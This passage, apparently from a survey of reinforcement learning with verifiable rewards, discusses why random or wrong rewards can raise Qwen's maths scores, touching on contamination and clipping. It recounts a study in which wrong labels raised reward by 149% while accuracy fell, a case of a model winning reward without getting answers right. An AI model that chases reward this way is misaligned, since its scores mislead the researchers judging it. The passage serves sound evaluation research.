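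Mao and colleagues conclude that neither contamination nor clipping is enough to explain the effect, and that it depends on abilities the model has but does not yet use reliably. This fits the finding that a prompt raised Qwen's score without training. Contamination may still have mattered for Qwen on MATH-500, where there is strong evidence that the model memorised problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the effect as an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

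Wrong rewards can also do lasting damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model on problems labeled with wrong, model-generated answers. The average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong answers matched what the policy already tended to write. The policy's responses became shorter and less varied, and its accuracy fell.

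None of these experiments replaced a preference reward model with random scores, so it is unknown how often random scores would produce similar gains in RLHF. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when researchers compare reward models using a Qwen policy and a maths test. If the policy can gain 20 points from random scores, two reward models of very different quality may appear to work equally well. Training the same policy with random scores would show how much of the gain depends on information from the reward model. Repeating the comparison with an OLMo or Llama policy would show whether the result depends on Qwen.
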